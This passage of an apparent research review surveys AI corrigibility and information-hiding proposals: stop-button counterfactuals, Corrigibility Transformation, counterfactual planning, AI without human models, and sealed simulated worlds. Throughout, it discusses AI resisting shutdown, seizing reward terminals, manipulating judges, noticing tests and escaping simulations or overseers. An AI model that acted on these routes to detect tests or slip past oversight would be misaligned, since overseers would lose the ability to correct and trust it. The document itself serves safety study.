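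For the meetup planner, an adversary could write episodes in which the objections happen to come right after the planner's suggestions. E and the guests' words would still be fixed in advance in each episode, so the planner would have nothing to gain from manipulation. But it would see many objections that look like reactions to its suggestions, and learn that they are still evidence of E. This looks more promising than tailcalled's verdict on worst cases suggests, although a dinner is very different from a maze. Nobody can calculate the best possible score for a dinner the way they can for a small maze. The proof also covers only behaviour that the simulator can produce, and real guests will do things that no simulated guest does.

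### Making the simulated guests more realistic

A more direct fix is to let simulated guests object when real ones would. tailcalled calls most forms of this "an absolute no-go" because the AI would then control when people react. To tailcalled, an intervention that leaves the AI partial control over people's behavior seemed extremely brittle.

That may be too strict for the planner. Designers could let a suggestion determine when guests speak while E alone determines what they want. The planner could then provoke an objection, but it would gain only information, much as if it had asked a question. This would remove most of the leak through timing.

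A smaller leak would remain, because real people also change what they want. A guest may hear a good argument for the lentils and start to want them. If simulated guests never changed their wishes, a planner that argued with guests would learn that they differ from real ones. If designers let E change too, the planner could earn its reward by talking people into whatever is easiest to serve, which is the manipulation that the fixed wishes were meant to prevent.

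### Ignoring one's own influence

In a comment under the post, tailcalled suggested combining realistic reactions with some form of myopia, in which training deliberately leaves out part of the AI's influence. Designers would run the current policy, record how people respond, and alter the recording so that people want a particular thing. They would hold the altered recording fixed while they improve the policy, then make a new recording. People would seem to react realistically, but no step of the training would reward the AI for changing how they react.

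In symbols, the score u(x, y) depends on the policy twice: directly, through x, and through the reactions it causes, y. Designers look for a policy π that is the best choice of x when y stays fixed at π:

u(π, π) = max over p of u(p, π)

tailcalled worried that a step of this procedure could make the policy worse, or that the procedure could go round in circles for ever. It is easy to imagine how. A planner proposes chili at noon, and the recording has guests objecting at 12:01. With the recording fixed, the planner learns to wait until 12:02 and propose something else. In the next recording nobody has heard a proposal by 12:01, so nobody objects, and the planner learns to propose something at noon again.

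To address this, tailcalled proposed maximising the difference u(π, π) − max over p of u(p, π). It is never positive, and it is zero exactly when the policy is the best response to its own recording. If a planner scores 0.7 against its recorded guests and the best alternative would score 0.9 against them, the difference is −0.2. But tailcalled noticed that the AI's influence on people now affects the objective again. A planner could raise the difference by making its guests so passive that no alternative would do any better.

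*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, uses myopia in another way. The AI may refuse any correction without penalty. Its reward for an action is the action's predicted value under its current goal if it did refuse, plus a small bonus for accepting. For example, say finishing a job is worth 10, and disabling the off-switch first lowers that by 1. An ordinary AI that expects a stop request gets 10 if it ignores the request, 9 if it disables the switch and 0 if it stops. Under the new rule, with a bonus of 0.1, it gets 10.1 for working normally and accepting the request, and at most 9.1 for disabling the switch. The AI therefore has no reason to resist, and it doesn't need false beliefs about how people behave.

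Myopic goals usually make an AI less capable because it stops planning ahead. Here, though, the predicted values already include the long-term results, and Hudson proves that under certain conditions the AI performs as well as before until a correction arrives. So far the method has been tested only on a small scale, in two grid worlds and, in the version of *Corrigibility Transformation* presented in 2026, on language models that wrote code and were given the goal in their prompts. The language models accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no change came.

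A planner built this way could take any number of corrections, but it would have no reason of its own to seek them. Hudson notes that the method doesn't make an AI keep people informed so they know when to step in, and that this depends on the goal the designers start with.

### Selecting situations instead of forcing them

tailcalled later proposed a version called conditional+counterfactual corrigibility. It returns to the stop button and its two terms, B_s for shutting down when people want that and V_f for doing the ordinary job when they don't. The new version first sorts natural runs into those in which people come to want a shutdown (S) and those in which they don't (F). It then computes both terms within each group:

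Control(C) = E[B_s | C] + E[V_f | C]

U = Control(S) + Control(F)

E[B_s | C] is the average of B_s over the runs in which condition C holds. In the S runs people already want to stop the AI, so the intervention that makes them want to stop it changes almost nothing. The other intervention likewise changes almost nothing in the F runs. Two of the four terms therefore describe people behaving more or less naturally, so real deployments no longer differ so much from the training.

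The weakness is that the AI's behaviour now affects which runs fall into which group. tailcalled imagined an AI that openly seizes the button and starts mass-producing paperclips. In the S runs people would quickly try to stop it, unless the intervention held them back, and the AI would learn which intervention was running. This resembles the trick with frightened operators that Soares had described. The F runs might deter the AI. If nobody wants to stop an openly dangerous AI, something extreme must have happened, such as a black hole swallowing the Earth, and the AI would score badly in those runs. tailcalled didn't think an AI should be safe for a reason like that, and wanted a more principled fix.

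### An AI that knows about the button and plans without it

All of tailcalled's versions try to keep the deployed AI from meeting evidence that contradicts its training. An older proposal, Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), doesn't need to, because it separates what an AI knows from the model it plans with. The AI learns about the real world as accurately as it can, including the button and the people around it. It then builds a second model, the planning world, which the designers have deliberately made wrong in one respect: pressing the button there doesn't stop the AI. The AI works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one, where a separate mechanism stops it if somebody presses the button.

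Learning the truth about the button makes no difference to this AI, because its plans never relied on that truth. Even a thousand bits of evidence that people react to the button would only improve the AI's model of people.

Holtman describes an AI that takes repeated feedback through an input terminal, where people can replace its reward function as often as they like. An AI that planned normally would try to seize the terminal. In Holtman's example, it can either make ten paperclips or type in a new reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step, and the second option has the higher expected reward even with only a 1% chance of success. In the safer design, the AI plans as if its present reward function will apply forever, whatever anyone types later. It then gains nothing by typing in a new one, so it makes the paperclips. When people do change the function, it makes new plans.

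A meetup planner of this kind could accept repeated objections. After "no beef" it would plan as though that instruction were final, and after "no lamb either" it would do the same with the new instruction. But it would lose some foresight. It might buy perishable ingredients for a group that changes its mind every week, because its plans don't account for the next change. It would also have no incentive to get a better instruction by asking whether anyone has allergies. Holtman acknowledges that designers can always make an AI indifferent to something by cutting connections in its planning world, and that the hard part is keeping its behaviour useful.

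Using the terminal also requires someone to turn the guests' complaints, hints and contradictory requests into a reward function, which was supposed to be the meetup planner's job. If the planner does this, it needs to learn what objections mean, and the designers again have to work out how to train it to do so. The design also requires a planning model with parts that designers can find and alter. Holtman argues that developers could adapt other kinds of learning system too, but warns that the most general method, rewarding the system for copying such a planner, might take impractically long to train.

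Holtman claims to remove only the direct incentive to interfere with the button, and indirect incentives can remain. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might consider threatening people until they help it. Because its planning world contains an accurate model of how people respond to threats, it would find that the threats work better if it first blocks access to the button.

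## AI systems that are told little about people

An AI can't plan effective threats unless it can predict how people will respond to them. In early 2019, Kumar, of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that safety researchers should put more work into AI without human models. A human model is whatever in an AI system lets it predict how people think or act. Most safety methods of the time required one because the AI learned its goals from people's choices, statements or approval.

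### Why a model of people could be dangerous

The main argument for telling an AI little about people is that its work is easier to check. Suppose a city wants an AI to design its transit system. Officials first run the AI on data from invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. If the AI has no human model, the designs probably look good because they are good, whereas an AI with a human model may have found designs that merely appeal to the officials.

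Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's designs are good and officials approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approval provides 3.2 bits of evidence that the design is good, and 90% of approved designs are good. If the AI has learned to make bad designs so appealing that officials approve 80% of them, an approval provides only 0.17 bits, and 53% of approved designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

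Removing the human model doesn't remove the problem entirely. When officials reject a flawed design, developers repair the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours systems whose flaws the officials can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when developers change the system, not throughout the system's search for a design.

They also worry about programming mistakes. If a mistake reverses an AI's goal, the result is probably worse when the goal is to satisfy human preferences than when it is to solve puzzles. A small mistake could also turn a system that predicts people well into one that manipulates them. And if an AI cares about what people value, outsiders can pressure it by threatening those things.

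Two further reasons for telling an AI little about people are more speculative. An AI might simulate people in such detail that the simulations could suffer. Because people pursue goals, an AI that models them might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make this second problem only slightly more likely.

### An AI that learns only science

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger described a system of this kind called STEM AI, which would train only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which interpret a network's internal computations, to make sure that the system doesn't reason about anything else.

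Hubinger expects that the best possible STEM AI would still be dangerous, because some aims that conflict with people's interests are useful for almost any goal. He hopes that an AI that never considers the outside world won't develop such aims in practice. But restricting its reasoning to science isn't quite enough, because while working on a permitted problem it could build a second model that reasons about the outside world. Developers would have to keep the network from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or ensure that every such search is aimed only at its immediate task. Either might be easier if the network doesn't model people, since a network that models goal-seeking people is more likely to become goal-seeking itself.

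The restriction would limit what the AI could be used for. STEM AI could help to cure diseases or develop new materials, and Hubinger thinks the profits could exceed those from any other advanced AI. But it couldn't write a letter or run a company. It also couldn't help with research on aligning AI with people, because its safety depends on its not thinking about people. He warns that its inventions could make it easier to build other powerful AI systems without making those systems any safer. Having it work on technology that might help alignment research, such as computer emulation of human brains, could partly address this, but he is unsure whether that would be possible or would help.

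### What ignorance of people hides

Most of these reasons concern manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim that an AI without a human model would fail to notice that it had left training. Hubinger's proposal is more relevant here, because a STEM AI that thinks only about the problems it is given doesn't think about the developers who train it.

Knowledge of people and knowledge of one's own training are separate. An AI could learn from novels how people deceive each other without finding out that developers train AI systems. Another AI could learn from physics papers how simulators round numbers, and recognise a simulation by its rounding errors, without knowing anything about people.

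Knowing little about people mainly weakens the evidence an AI system gets from them about how its training differs from deployment. For example, an AI meetup planner that couldn't predict its guests' quirks would learn less from when they objected, but it would also be worse at planning meetups.

STEM AI avoids some of this conflict because its work in deployment doesn't involve people either. A theorem looks the same whether it is a training exercise or a problem from a mathematician who needs the proof, so designers could make training and deployment far more alike than they could for an assistant. Some differences would remain, since training problems usually have known answers and the problems people most want solved don't. Data from a real laboratory also has irregularities that simulated data lacks. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about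 whoever designed them.

### Honest answers and predicted answers

In June 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered hiding information about people from an AI for another purpose, to get it to answer questions honestly. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes developers who train an AI to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about what is happening in the world. They use only training questions that people can answer reliably.

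Christiano hopes the AI will learn the "intended policy", which is to report what it knows. If it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger. But the AI could score just as well with an "instrumental policy", which gives whatever answer scores best, for instance by predicting what a person would say. The two policies give the same answers to the training questions but differ when a person would get the answer wrong.

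This is again a gap between training and deployment, but an AI that predicts people's answers doesn't need to notice it. It can follow the same rule in both, like the game-playing agent that always ran to the end of the level. Hiding information about people would help by making this rule harder to learn. Other instrumental policies might behave differently in deployment. For example, an AI that answers well only to get a good score has no reason to continue once it realises that nobody is scoring it.

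### Reusing a model of people

An AI that makes money already has to predict people, so it can use the same ability to predict how they would answer. Christiano worries that this takes less additional learning than answering honestly, which requires the AI to translate its own knowledge into ordinary language.

Suppose a network were an ordinary program in which a model of how people answer questions took 1,000 lines of code, connecting it to the questions took another 20, and the honest translation took 300. If the AI's job has already required it to learn the 1,000 lines, predicting people takes only 20 more. If training favours the shorter addition, the AI learns to predict people. If the AI starts with no knowledge of people, predicting them takes 1,020 lines, so honesty is easier.

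Hiding information about people would solve this problem if none of it leaked. But in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano says that some leakage seems inevitable, because the things people make reveal how they think. For example, a city map shows which things people treat as separate objects and which they bother to name. An AI that studies the map for other reasons can reuse this information to predict answers.

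With the numbers above, honesty remains easier until the AI has picked up 720 of the 1,000 lines. This fits Christiano's view that moderate leakage might be fine, although he would be uncomfortable relying on it. Real training also isn't limited to two complete programs, and he expects that it might find a policy between honesty and prediction that uses whatever has leaked.

### Learning people's view of the world from their answers

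An AI can also arrive at predicted answers without a ready-made model of people. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano imagines an AI that describes the world differently from people. It might represent a room as many small moving parts, while a person thinks of chairs and cats. To answer honestly, the AI needs a translation, c, from its description to the person's.

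It could avoid learning c by taking a detour. It would predict what a camera in the room shows, then work out what a person watching the video would believe. Let s′ be the state of the room in the AI's description, and O′(s′) the video that this state produces. Let s be a state in the person's description, and O(s) the video that the person would expect from it. The detour gives the AI a different translation:

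c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

This is the person's belief about the room after seeing the video. The two translations give different answers when the video is misleading:

| What has happened | Answer using c | Answer using c* |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is in the room and the camera works | There is a cat | There is a cat |
| The room is empty and a hacked camera shows a cat | The camera is showing a false picture | There is a cat |

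If all the training questions are about rooms with working cameras, both translations get a perfect score. Christiano suspects that c* may be simpler to learn, because it requires only the person's general picture of the world and how that picture relates to what they see. He isn't confident of this, and says that people don't really think the way his example assumes.

Hiding information about people doesn't block the detour, because an AI that trains on 100,000 videos with people's answers can infer from those answers how people interpret what they see. Developers can't withhold the answers and still train the AI to answer questions in this way.

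### Keeping facts from a system that keeps improving

Christiano's more general objection is that hiding information is "security through obscurity", security engineers' term for a defence that depends on attackers not knowing how it works. Safety would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from an AI that keeps getting better at working things out. Soares later objected to the stop button proposal for much the same reason.

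Christiano sometimes hopes that training can be too complex for an AI to predict, but he means training that involves other AI systems, so that the complexity can grow along with the AI. He compares this to keeping a cryptographic key secret rather than hiding how the cipher works.

He concluded that hiding information probably wasn't a good way to get honest answers, and he strongly preferred methods that work even if an AI understands people and its own training well. He had sketched one such method in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, which he described as very much a work in progress. It would change the learning process so that the effort spent on honest answers also narrows down the possible human models, removing some of honesty's disadvantage.

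But he didn't rule out hiding information. It defeated some of his arguments for why honest answers are hard to get, and he could imagine returning to it if other approaches failed, though he was "not nearly that desperate yet". In the comments he also considered training a network against an adversary that tries to extract the hidden facts. This only works as a test if the adversary doesn't already know those facts.

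### Limiting what an AI can work out

Even an AI that receives few observations of people may be able to infer what it wasn't told about them. It could talk to a programmer for a while and then, with enough computing power, search through possible simulations of the world for one that contains that programmer, and use it to predict what the programmer will do next. What an AI learns by computing rather than by observing is called logical information.

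Designers could in principle limit what an AI knows about people by limiting what it computes. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it counts everything that a reasoner with unlimited computing power could extract from the observations, while a real AI has to extract that information by thinking.

The simplest limit is to allow an AI no computation at all, which would prevent it from manipulating anyone but also from curing cancer. Designers would like an AI that can think hard about cancer but can't predict the person who judges its work.

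One proposal explores this with a simple model. A person in a box, H, reads plans and might approve only those that clearly describe a cure for cancer. An agent writes the plans. Before it runs any computation X, it must ask an overseer, a program that predicts at least as well as the agent does. The overseer uses the list K of earlier results to estimate how H would respond to plans. It then compares two sets of estimates:

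P(H | K) and P(H | K and X = x)

The second set includes the new result, x. If x would make the estimates much more accurate, the overseer refuses. Otherwise X runs and x is added to K.

The argument for safety is that the overseer is at least as good at predicting as the agent, so if the agent could use K to predict H well, the overseer could too. But the overseer has refused every computation that would let it predict H well. The agent therefore can't predict H well either, so it can't find the wording that would get a worthless plan approved.

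The model turns out to have many flaws. Several of them let the agent learn about H despite the limit:

- A refusal is informative. It tells the agent that X has something to do with H.
- The limit may measure the wrong thing. Suppose H answers yes or no and explains each refusal. The agent could remove its one bit of uncertainty about the yes or no while becoming one bit less certain about the explanation. Its total uncertainty would stay the same, but it would know which plans H approves.
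- Observations count too. With enough records of human behaviour, even a simple learning program might find manipulative messages without computing anything that looks like a model of a person. The agent could also learn the result of a forbidden computation by seeing it on another computer's screen.
- If the overseer can already predict H perfectly, no result improves its estimates and it approves everything. The limit also comes too late if the agent knows enough about H at the start.
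- As K grows, the overseer needs more time just to read it. With more time to think, it may find that results it approved long ago reveal a lot about H.

A more serious problem is that an approved computation could itself be a superintelligent agent. It might be unrelated to H when the overseer approves it, and then take control of the original agent. It could also search for results that the overseer would wrongly judge harmless.

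Even without such an opponent, the overseer's job is extremely difficult. If it judges a computation by all its possible results, it has to draw sensible conclusions from results that are false. The safety argument also depends on very strong guarantees about how accurately the overseer predicts. Considering H's response to every possible plan before every computation would be very slow.

A strict limit would stop the agent from doing much that is useful. A better method for inverting matrices helps with cancer research but also, a little, with predicting people. Studying anything people made reveals something about them. Worst of all, looking for a good plan means looking for one that H would approve, and whether H would approve a plan is information about H. If the overseer lets the agent learn how H would respond to some plans, the agent can search those plans for manipulative ones.

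Finally, an agent can do great harm without understanding people well. It could set off weapons, or find a crude form of manipulation that takes little thought. It would also benefit from destroying the overseer. Designers might try to prevent this by also forbidding computations about the agent, the overseer and K, but that rule would forbid everything, because every approved result is added to K and so reveals something about K.

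The same method would be no easier to use for hiding the regime. The overseer would have to refuse any computation that revealed too much about the AI's training, and a pattern of refusals would be a clue that somebody was hiding something about it.

### How much an AI must know about what people want

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later joined DeepMind, didn't dispute Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning, but he thought avoiding human models would sacrifice too much performance. His argument also uses bits, but they measure information about what people want from an AI, not about its regime. Each bit halves the number of behaviours the AI might adopt. Picking out one behaviour from a million takes about 20 bits, but a general instruction to avoid large side effects provides only a few.

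According to Shah, the most useful AI systems will be those that get the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly. A system that does this well must understand people, so it has a human model even if its designers never intended to build one. A system without a human model has to work with fewer bits, and its usefulness will have an upper limit. Shah compares Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

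One reply is that people can keep most of this information to themselves and give the AI a precise task. Shah's own example of superhuman science without human models was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The scientists choose the protein and know why they care about it, and the program only has to predict the shape. This works well when people can specify exactly what they want, but badly for something like a transit system, because any list of requirements is likely to leave out things passengers care about. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty and say nobody knows how to turn vague wishes into correct specifications automatically without modelling people.

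Shah also doubted that developers could settle for less useful AI while competing with one another. They could if the whole world agreed to do so, or if one developer were so far ahead that it could use its AI to stop others from building dangerous systems. In the second case, the AI would have to help with the plan without considering how anyone would react to it, so the developer would probably be limited to plans that people had devised, with the AI supplying only the technology.

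### Oversight teaches an AI about people

Garrabrant and Shah discussed their disagreement in February 2021, and Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He thought that after 20 years of serious work, researchers might be able to look inside a network and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But if it was thinking about people, he saw no hope of telling whether it was trying to manipulate them or doing what they had asked. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

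Shah replied that how much an AI models people depends mostly on its task. A system working on physics needs to know little about them, while one working in sales needs to know a lot. Garrabrant answered that the training method matters too, because in many safety methods people judge an AI's reasoning as well as its results.

This persuaded Shah, who said he hadn't appreciated the point before. People can often check a result in physics by a standard that has little to do with human psychology. They have no such standard for good reasoning, so their feedback on an AI's reasoning also reveals how they think. Shah guessed that this kind of feedback would give a physics AI ten times as much information about people, though he admitted he had made up the number. He thought it would add only about 1% for a sales AI.

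Feedback on reasoning also shows the AI that somebody is examining its thoughts. If the feedback stops at deployment, its absence is evidence that training is over.

Without this feedback, the AI would have to discover by itself how to reason, through something like evolution, and its reasoning could become so strange that nobody could check it. Garrabrant considered this a different kind of risk from manipulation and wasn't sure which was worse. He wanted researchers to study both approaches because he wasn't satisfied with either. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work, though he still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

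A commenter on Bensinger's transcript proposed a compromise, an AI that understands people only as well as a five-year-old does but has no such limit on physical tasks. It could follow simple instructions but would be poor at manipulating people. The comment doesn't explain how developers would stop it from learning more. Another commenter objected that companies have every incentive to use whatever gives the best results for the least money. Shah answered that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives and had left them out because they probably agreed on their strength. Developers have since built the most capable general-purpose systems by training them on enormous amounts of human writing, and researchers have begun to test what happens when they filter that writing.

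Shah thought STEM AI might be the safer choice for systems slightly more capable than people, but much more frightening for systems far more capable than people. An AI that wanted more resources would have a reason to study the outside world. It could learn about people very quickly and then turn against them, and its developers would never have trained it to help people. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a system forever.

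An audience member suggested that an AI could reason about agents in general, suspect that some agent was running its enclosure, and attack without learning that the agent was human. Garrabrant found this less worrying than an AI that knows about people, but he wasn't sure that a very powerful AI could do its work without thinking about agents at all.

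## AI raised in a sealed simulated world

Developers could hide the whole real world from an AI, not just facts about people. They would raise it inside a computer simulation that contains no information about our world and watch how it behaves before deciding whether to use it. If the AI believes the simulation is real, it has no reason to behave well just to impress its makers.

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed raising AI in a sealed simulated world in a 2009 talk in New York. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, lists his four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no "red pills", allow no external input, and go slow. A red pill, named after the pill in the film *The Matrix*, is anything inside the simulation that lets an inhabitant out.

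### Why Chalmers gave up on a perfect seal

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) develops the idea of a sealed simulated world as a precaution against AI systems that design ever more intelligent successors. Nothing the AI systems did in the simulation would affect anything outside it, so people could check whether they were benign before giving them access to our world.

He then argues that a perfectly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. People have to observe the world to learn anything from it, and what they observe affects them. They also have the power to release the AI. An AI that knew about them could describe all the diseases it would cure if they let it out. Even without a conversation, an AI with access to human writing could learn enough psychology to behave in whatever way would persuade its observers to release it. Designers therefore have to stop information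 from leaking in as well as out, so they can't talk to the AI or give it facts about people.

The people who design a simulated world can't hide everything about themselves from an AI inside it, because the world's design is evidence about them. Chalmers imagines the inhabitants starting an "unintelligent design" movement to look for flaws in their world that reveal its designers' weaknesses. He recommends removing such quirks, along with any hint that the world has designers at all. But he thinks an AI far more intelligent than people might find hints the designers had missed, or plan an escape just because designers might exist.

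Chalmers concludes that a superintelligent AI that wants to escape almost certainly will. He still recommends virtual worlds for early systems, at or slightly above human level, because these worlds would probably give people some time to observe an AI safely. The 2010 paper changes "no external input" to "minimize input".

### Cannell's fantasy worlds

Jake Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) offers a more detailed plan and is much more optimistic. The simulated worlds, which Cannell calls simboxes, are mainly for testing architectures (the designs from which individual AI agents develop) to find out which ones produce agents that are both intelligent and altruistic.

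The agents would grow up together in a low-technology world, usually a fantasy setting in which magic replaces technology. Figuring out how the magic works would test their inventiveness, and some spells could stand in for inventions such as nuclear weapons. In one possible final test, the most successful agent would gain enough power to either bring all the other agents back to life and die itself, or rule forever while the others stay dead.

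Cannell would keep the internet, modern technology, and even words such as "computation" and "simulation" out of the simulation. Human judges could see almost everything in it. They would score the agents' behaviour and could search their thoughts and memories. The agents would never learn their scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. Most agents would live and die in the simulation, and only a result of a few bits would leave it.

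The judges' opinions would still influence later agents, because developers would keep the architectures that scored well. Picking the best of 1,000 architectures passes on about ten bits about what the judges like, which is far too little to describe the judges or their world. But repeated selection could favour hidden faults. Kumar and Garrabrant gave the same warning about AI systems without human models.

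### Why the agents might not suspect anything

Cannell argues that the agents would be less able than we are to tell whether they live in a simulation, because they would lack the concepts needed even to ask the question. Their senses would also have developed in the simulated world, so an agent raised in a cartoon would find the cartoon normal and our world strange.

Agents raised in a sealed simulation would have nothing to compare their world with, like an AI that knows only its training. If their sun had always moved in small jumps, they would probably conclude that this is how suns move.

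Cannell also argues that intelligence achieves little without accumulated knowledge. A genius like Einstein, raised in a village around 400 BCE, might at best have become another Plato, but would more likely have become a farmer. Cannell grants that Plato vaguely anticipated the idea of a simulated world, but thinks he was billions of lifetimes away from being able to escape one.

A superintelligence with vast computing power might infer roughly what our world is like from a single short life. Cannell thinks it would need about as much computing power as all of human civilisation, which its developers would almost certainly notice. One commenter on McCluskey's *Blog post review* (2022), a long assessment of the plan, objected that an AI that programs better than people could fit much more intelligence into the same hardware. Cannell's agents would find this difficult, because their world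 would contain no computers they could use to rewrite themselves.

In forum comments, "Nate", apparently Nate Soares, suggests that an AI could tell whether it was in a simulation by checking whether the stock market looked real or whether it could explain its own origin. McCluskey replies that people can recognise a fake stock market only if they know real ones well, and that an AI in a simbox would do little better. McCluskey adds that people can't fully explain their own origins either, and that this isn't what led them to wonder about simulations. In a fantasy world, magic could provide a coherent origin story.

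These replies make it plausible that the agents wouldn't work out that they were running on a computer. But they might still suspect that someone was watching and judging them, since many people have believed this without knowing anything about computers.

### Gods as a form of test awareness

Cannell worries less about escape than about an agent that believes its life is a test and that good behaviour earns a reward after death, because such an agent may act altruistically for selfish reasons. He notes that human societies have repeatedly come to believe in an afterlife and divine judgement, and remarks that our own world, if it is a simbox, seems poorly designed.

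Even a slight suspicion that a judge exists could spoil the test by leading a selfish agent to make the same choice as an altruist. Suppose a selfish agent values permanent power at 1 and its own death at 0, and thinks that if there is a judge, sacrificing itself will earn it an afterlife worth 1,000. It will sacrifice itself once it gives the judge's existence a probability above 0.1%. An agent that started at odds of a million to one against would reach that point after about ten bits of evidence, half of what it would need to reach even odds.

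The judges could examine the agent's thoughts to learn why it made the choice, but Cannell thinks this may take too many resources to do for nearly every important decision. He would rather design cultures that don't believe in divine judgement, or whose gods judge people by rules unrelated to altruism. The Aztecs, for example, had a special paradise for people who died by lightning, drowning or certain diseases. He is encouraged by Confucianism, which has little concern with an afterlife, and by the variety of ancient Greek philosophy.

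McCluskey thinks that Cannell overestimates how closely AI systems will resemble people, and that religions of this kind need larger populations than a simulation could support. Such a limit would make organised religion less of a concern, but a single agent could still suspect that it was being judged.

### Design choices that give the world away

Some oddities would come from limits on computing power. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 high-end graphics chips could run 100 to 1,000 agents at normal speed or faster, but only if they shared most of their memories and skills. A hundred agents that pooled their experience would learn almost a hundred times as fast as a single agent would. If they all lived in the same world, learning that fast might make the world seem unreal, so Cannell would spread them over a hundred parallel worlds. Agents might still receive memories from the other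 worlds, and he suggests letting these appear as dreams.

The size of the simulated world is another difficulty. McCluskey worries that agents who see few resources would be less ambitious than they would be in our world, which would make the test too easy. A world that appeared to have astronomical resources would avoid this, but an agent might then try to build a planet-sized computer. The simulation couldn't run it, and the agent might learn from the failure that its world was simulated.

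Cannell answered that his worlds would have no computers of any size. Minds would be separate from matter, and the worlds' physics wouldn't support computation. Chalmers had considered a similar arrangement in 2010, mainly because it needs less computing power. He expected that inhabitants who examined their own bodies would find no brains and conclude, like Descartes, that mind and matter are distinct.

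This removes the clue, but it also makes the test less informative, because testers can't see what an AI would do with computers in a world that has none. McCluskey wanted to know, for instance, whether an AI would help people copy their minds onto computers without pressuring them to do it. Cannell agreed that this was an important test and said it might be harder to set up in a world whose physics doesn't allow computing.

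Language could also reveal our world to an agent inside the simulation. Cannell expects human writers to invent the worlds with help from language models, and says the simplest useful simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model. That model would have learned from human writing, but it would have to avoid modern ideas throughout an agent's life. If a villager says he has "run out of steam" in a world without steam engines, he leaks a little information about ours. McCluskey asks how much fiction security-minded authors would have to write to create many rich worlds safely.

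The agents couldn't be ordinary language models, because those have already read about computers, simulations and AI safety tests. Cannell advises against putting an AI that has absorbed much of the internet into a simbox. His main concern is that its knowledge of simulations could spoil the test, though it might also be hard to contain.

### Work that needs facts about our world

An AI in a perfectly sealed world can't cure malaria because it doesn't know the disease exists. Chalmers acknowledges that many benefits of advanced AI may depend on giving it access to our world.

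Even a short description of a problem, given to the AI without explanation, would look out of place. A protein made of 300 amino acids, each of which can be one of 20 kinds, takes about 1,300 bits to specify, and nothing in a world of magic would explain where the sequence came from. Only some of those bits would count as evidence of an outside world, but ten bits were enough to change the selfish agent's choice. If developers disguised the sequence as a spell, they would still have to test the answer in a real laboratory and send back corrections, each of which would contain more information about real chemistry. A purely mathematical problem would reveal less, as with the AI systems that learn only science.

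Cannell avoids the problem by not asking the agents to do any useful work. Developers use them only to learn which architecture is worth using, then train a new AI with that architecture in the real world. He argues that this adds little training, since developers make many exploratory runs anyway. If they made all N of their runs in simboxes, they would need only one more, for a total of N + 1.

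McCluskey is less hopeful about the cost. Evolution may have taken half a billion years to find the instincts that lead people to learn altruism, and finding substitutes by trial and error might take too many simulations to be practical. McCluskey expects that by default the project would fail, either because it would cost too much to compete with other approaches or because developers would release AI systems without enough testing.

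### What changes at release

Chalmers would release an AI gradually. If it seemed benign, people would first allow limited communication, and later let it act in our world and access its own code. If it didn't seem benign, they could leave it in isolation. He thinks turning off a simulated world with conscious inhabitants would be a form of genocide, so he suggests running the simulation more slowly instead.

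The first message from outside would give the AI most of the evidence that its designers had withheld. Its earlier behaviour would still be some evidence of its aims, because an AI that suspected nothing had no reason to pretend. But those aims concerned the inhabitants of its own world. The observers' evidence would not show how the AI would respond to learning that another kind of being existed, that this being had deceived it all its life, and that its companions might be running in slow motion or sitting in storage.

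Developers could rehearse the release by moving the AI into a second simulation and telling it that this one was real. But an AI that has just learned that its first world was a simulation has good reason to doubt that the second is real, and it might keep doubting even after a genuine release. Chalmers argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that even we can't rule out that we live in a simulation.

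Under Cannell's plan no agent has to go through this discovery, because the AI that people finally use has information about the real world from the start. The uncertainty is instead whether an architecture that produced altruistic agents in a fantasy world will do the same here. McCluskey mentions that it might not if an AI improves itself rapidly in our world after something about the simbox had prevented it from doing so there. He puts the chance of this below 1%. That seems low for worlds without computers, where agents have nothing on which to build a better AI.

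Cannell says that what an AI becomes depends above all on the environment it learns in. He argues that an architecture that would be completely unsafe if trained on the internet could be completely safe in a simbox. If so, good behaviour in a simbox is weak evidence about how an AI with the same architecture will behave after learning from the internet.

Cannell's answer is to run many simboxes of different complexity, measure how altruism changes as the agents become more capable, and use the trend to predict how the final AI will behave. But the measurements would all come from agents that knew nothing about simulations, while the final AI would know about them and could read about the simboxes. To find out what difference that knowledge makes, developers would have to test agents that have it. Cannell wants to avoid such tests because the agents might realise they were being tested.

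## Language models trained on filtered text

Cannell advised against putting language models into sealed simulations because they have already read about computers, simulations and AI safety tests. Developers could instead try to keep models from reading about these subjects by leaving documents out of the pretraining data, a practice known as data filtering. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents.

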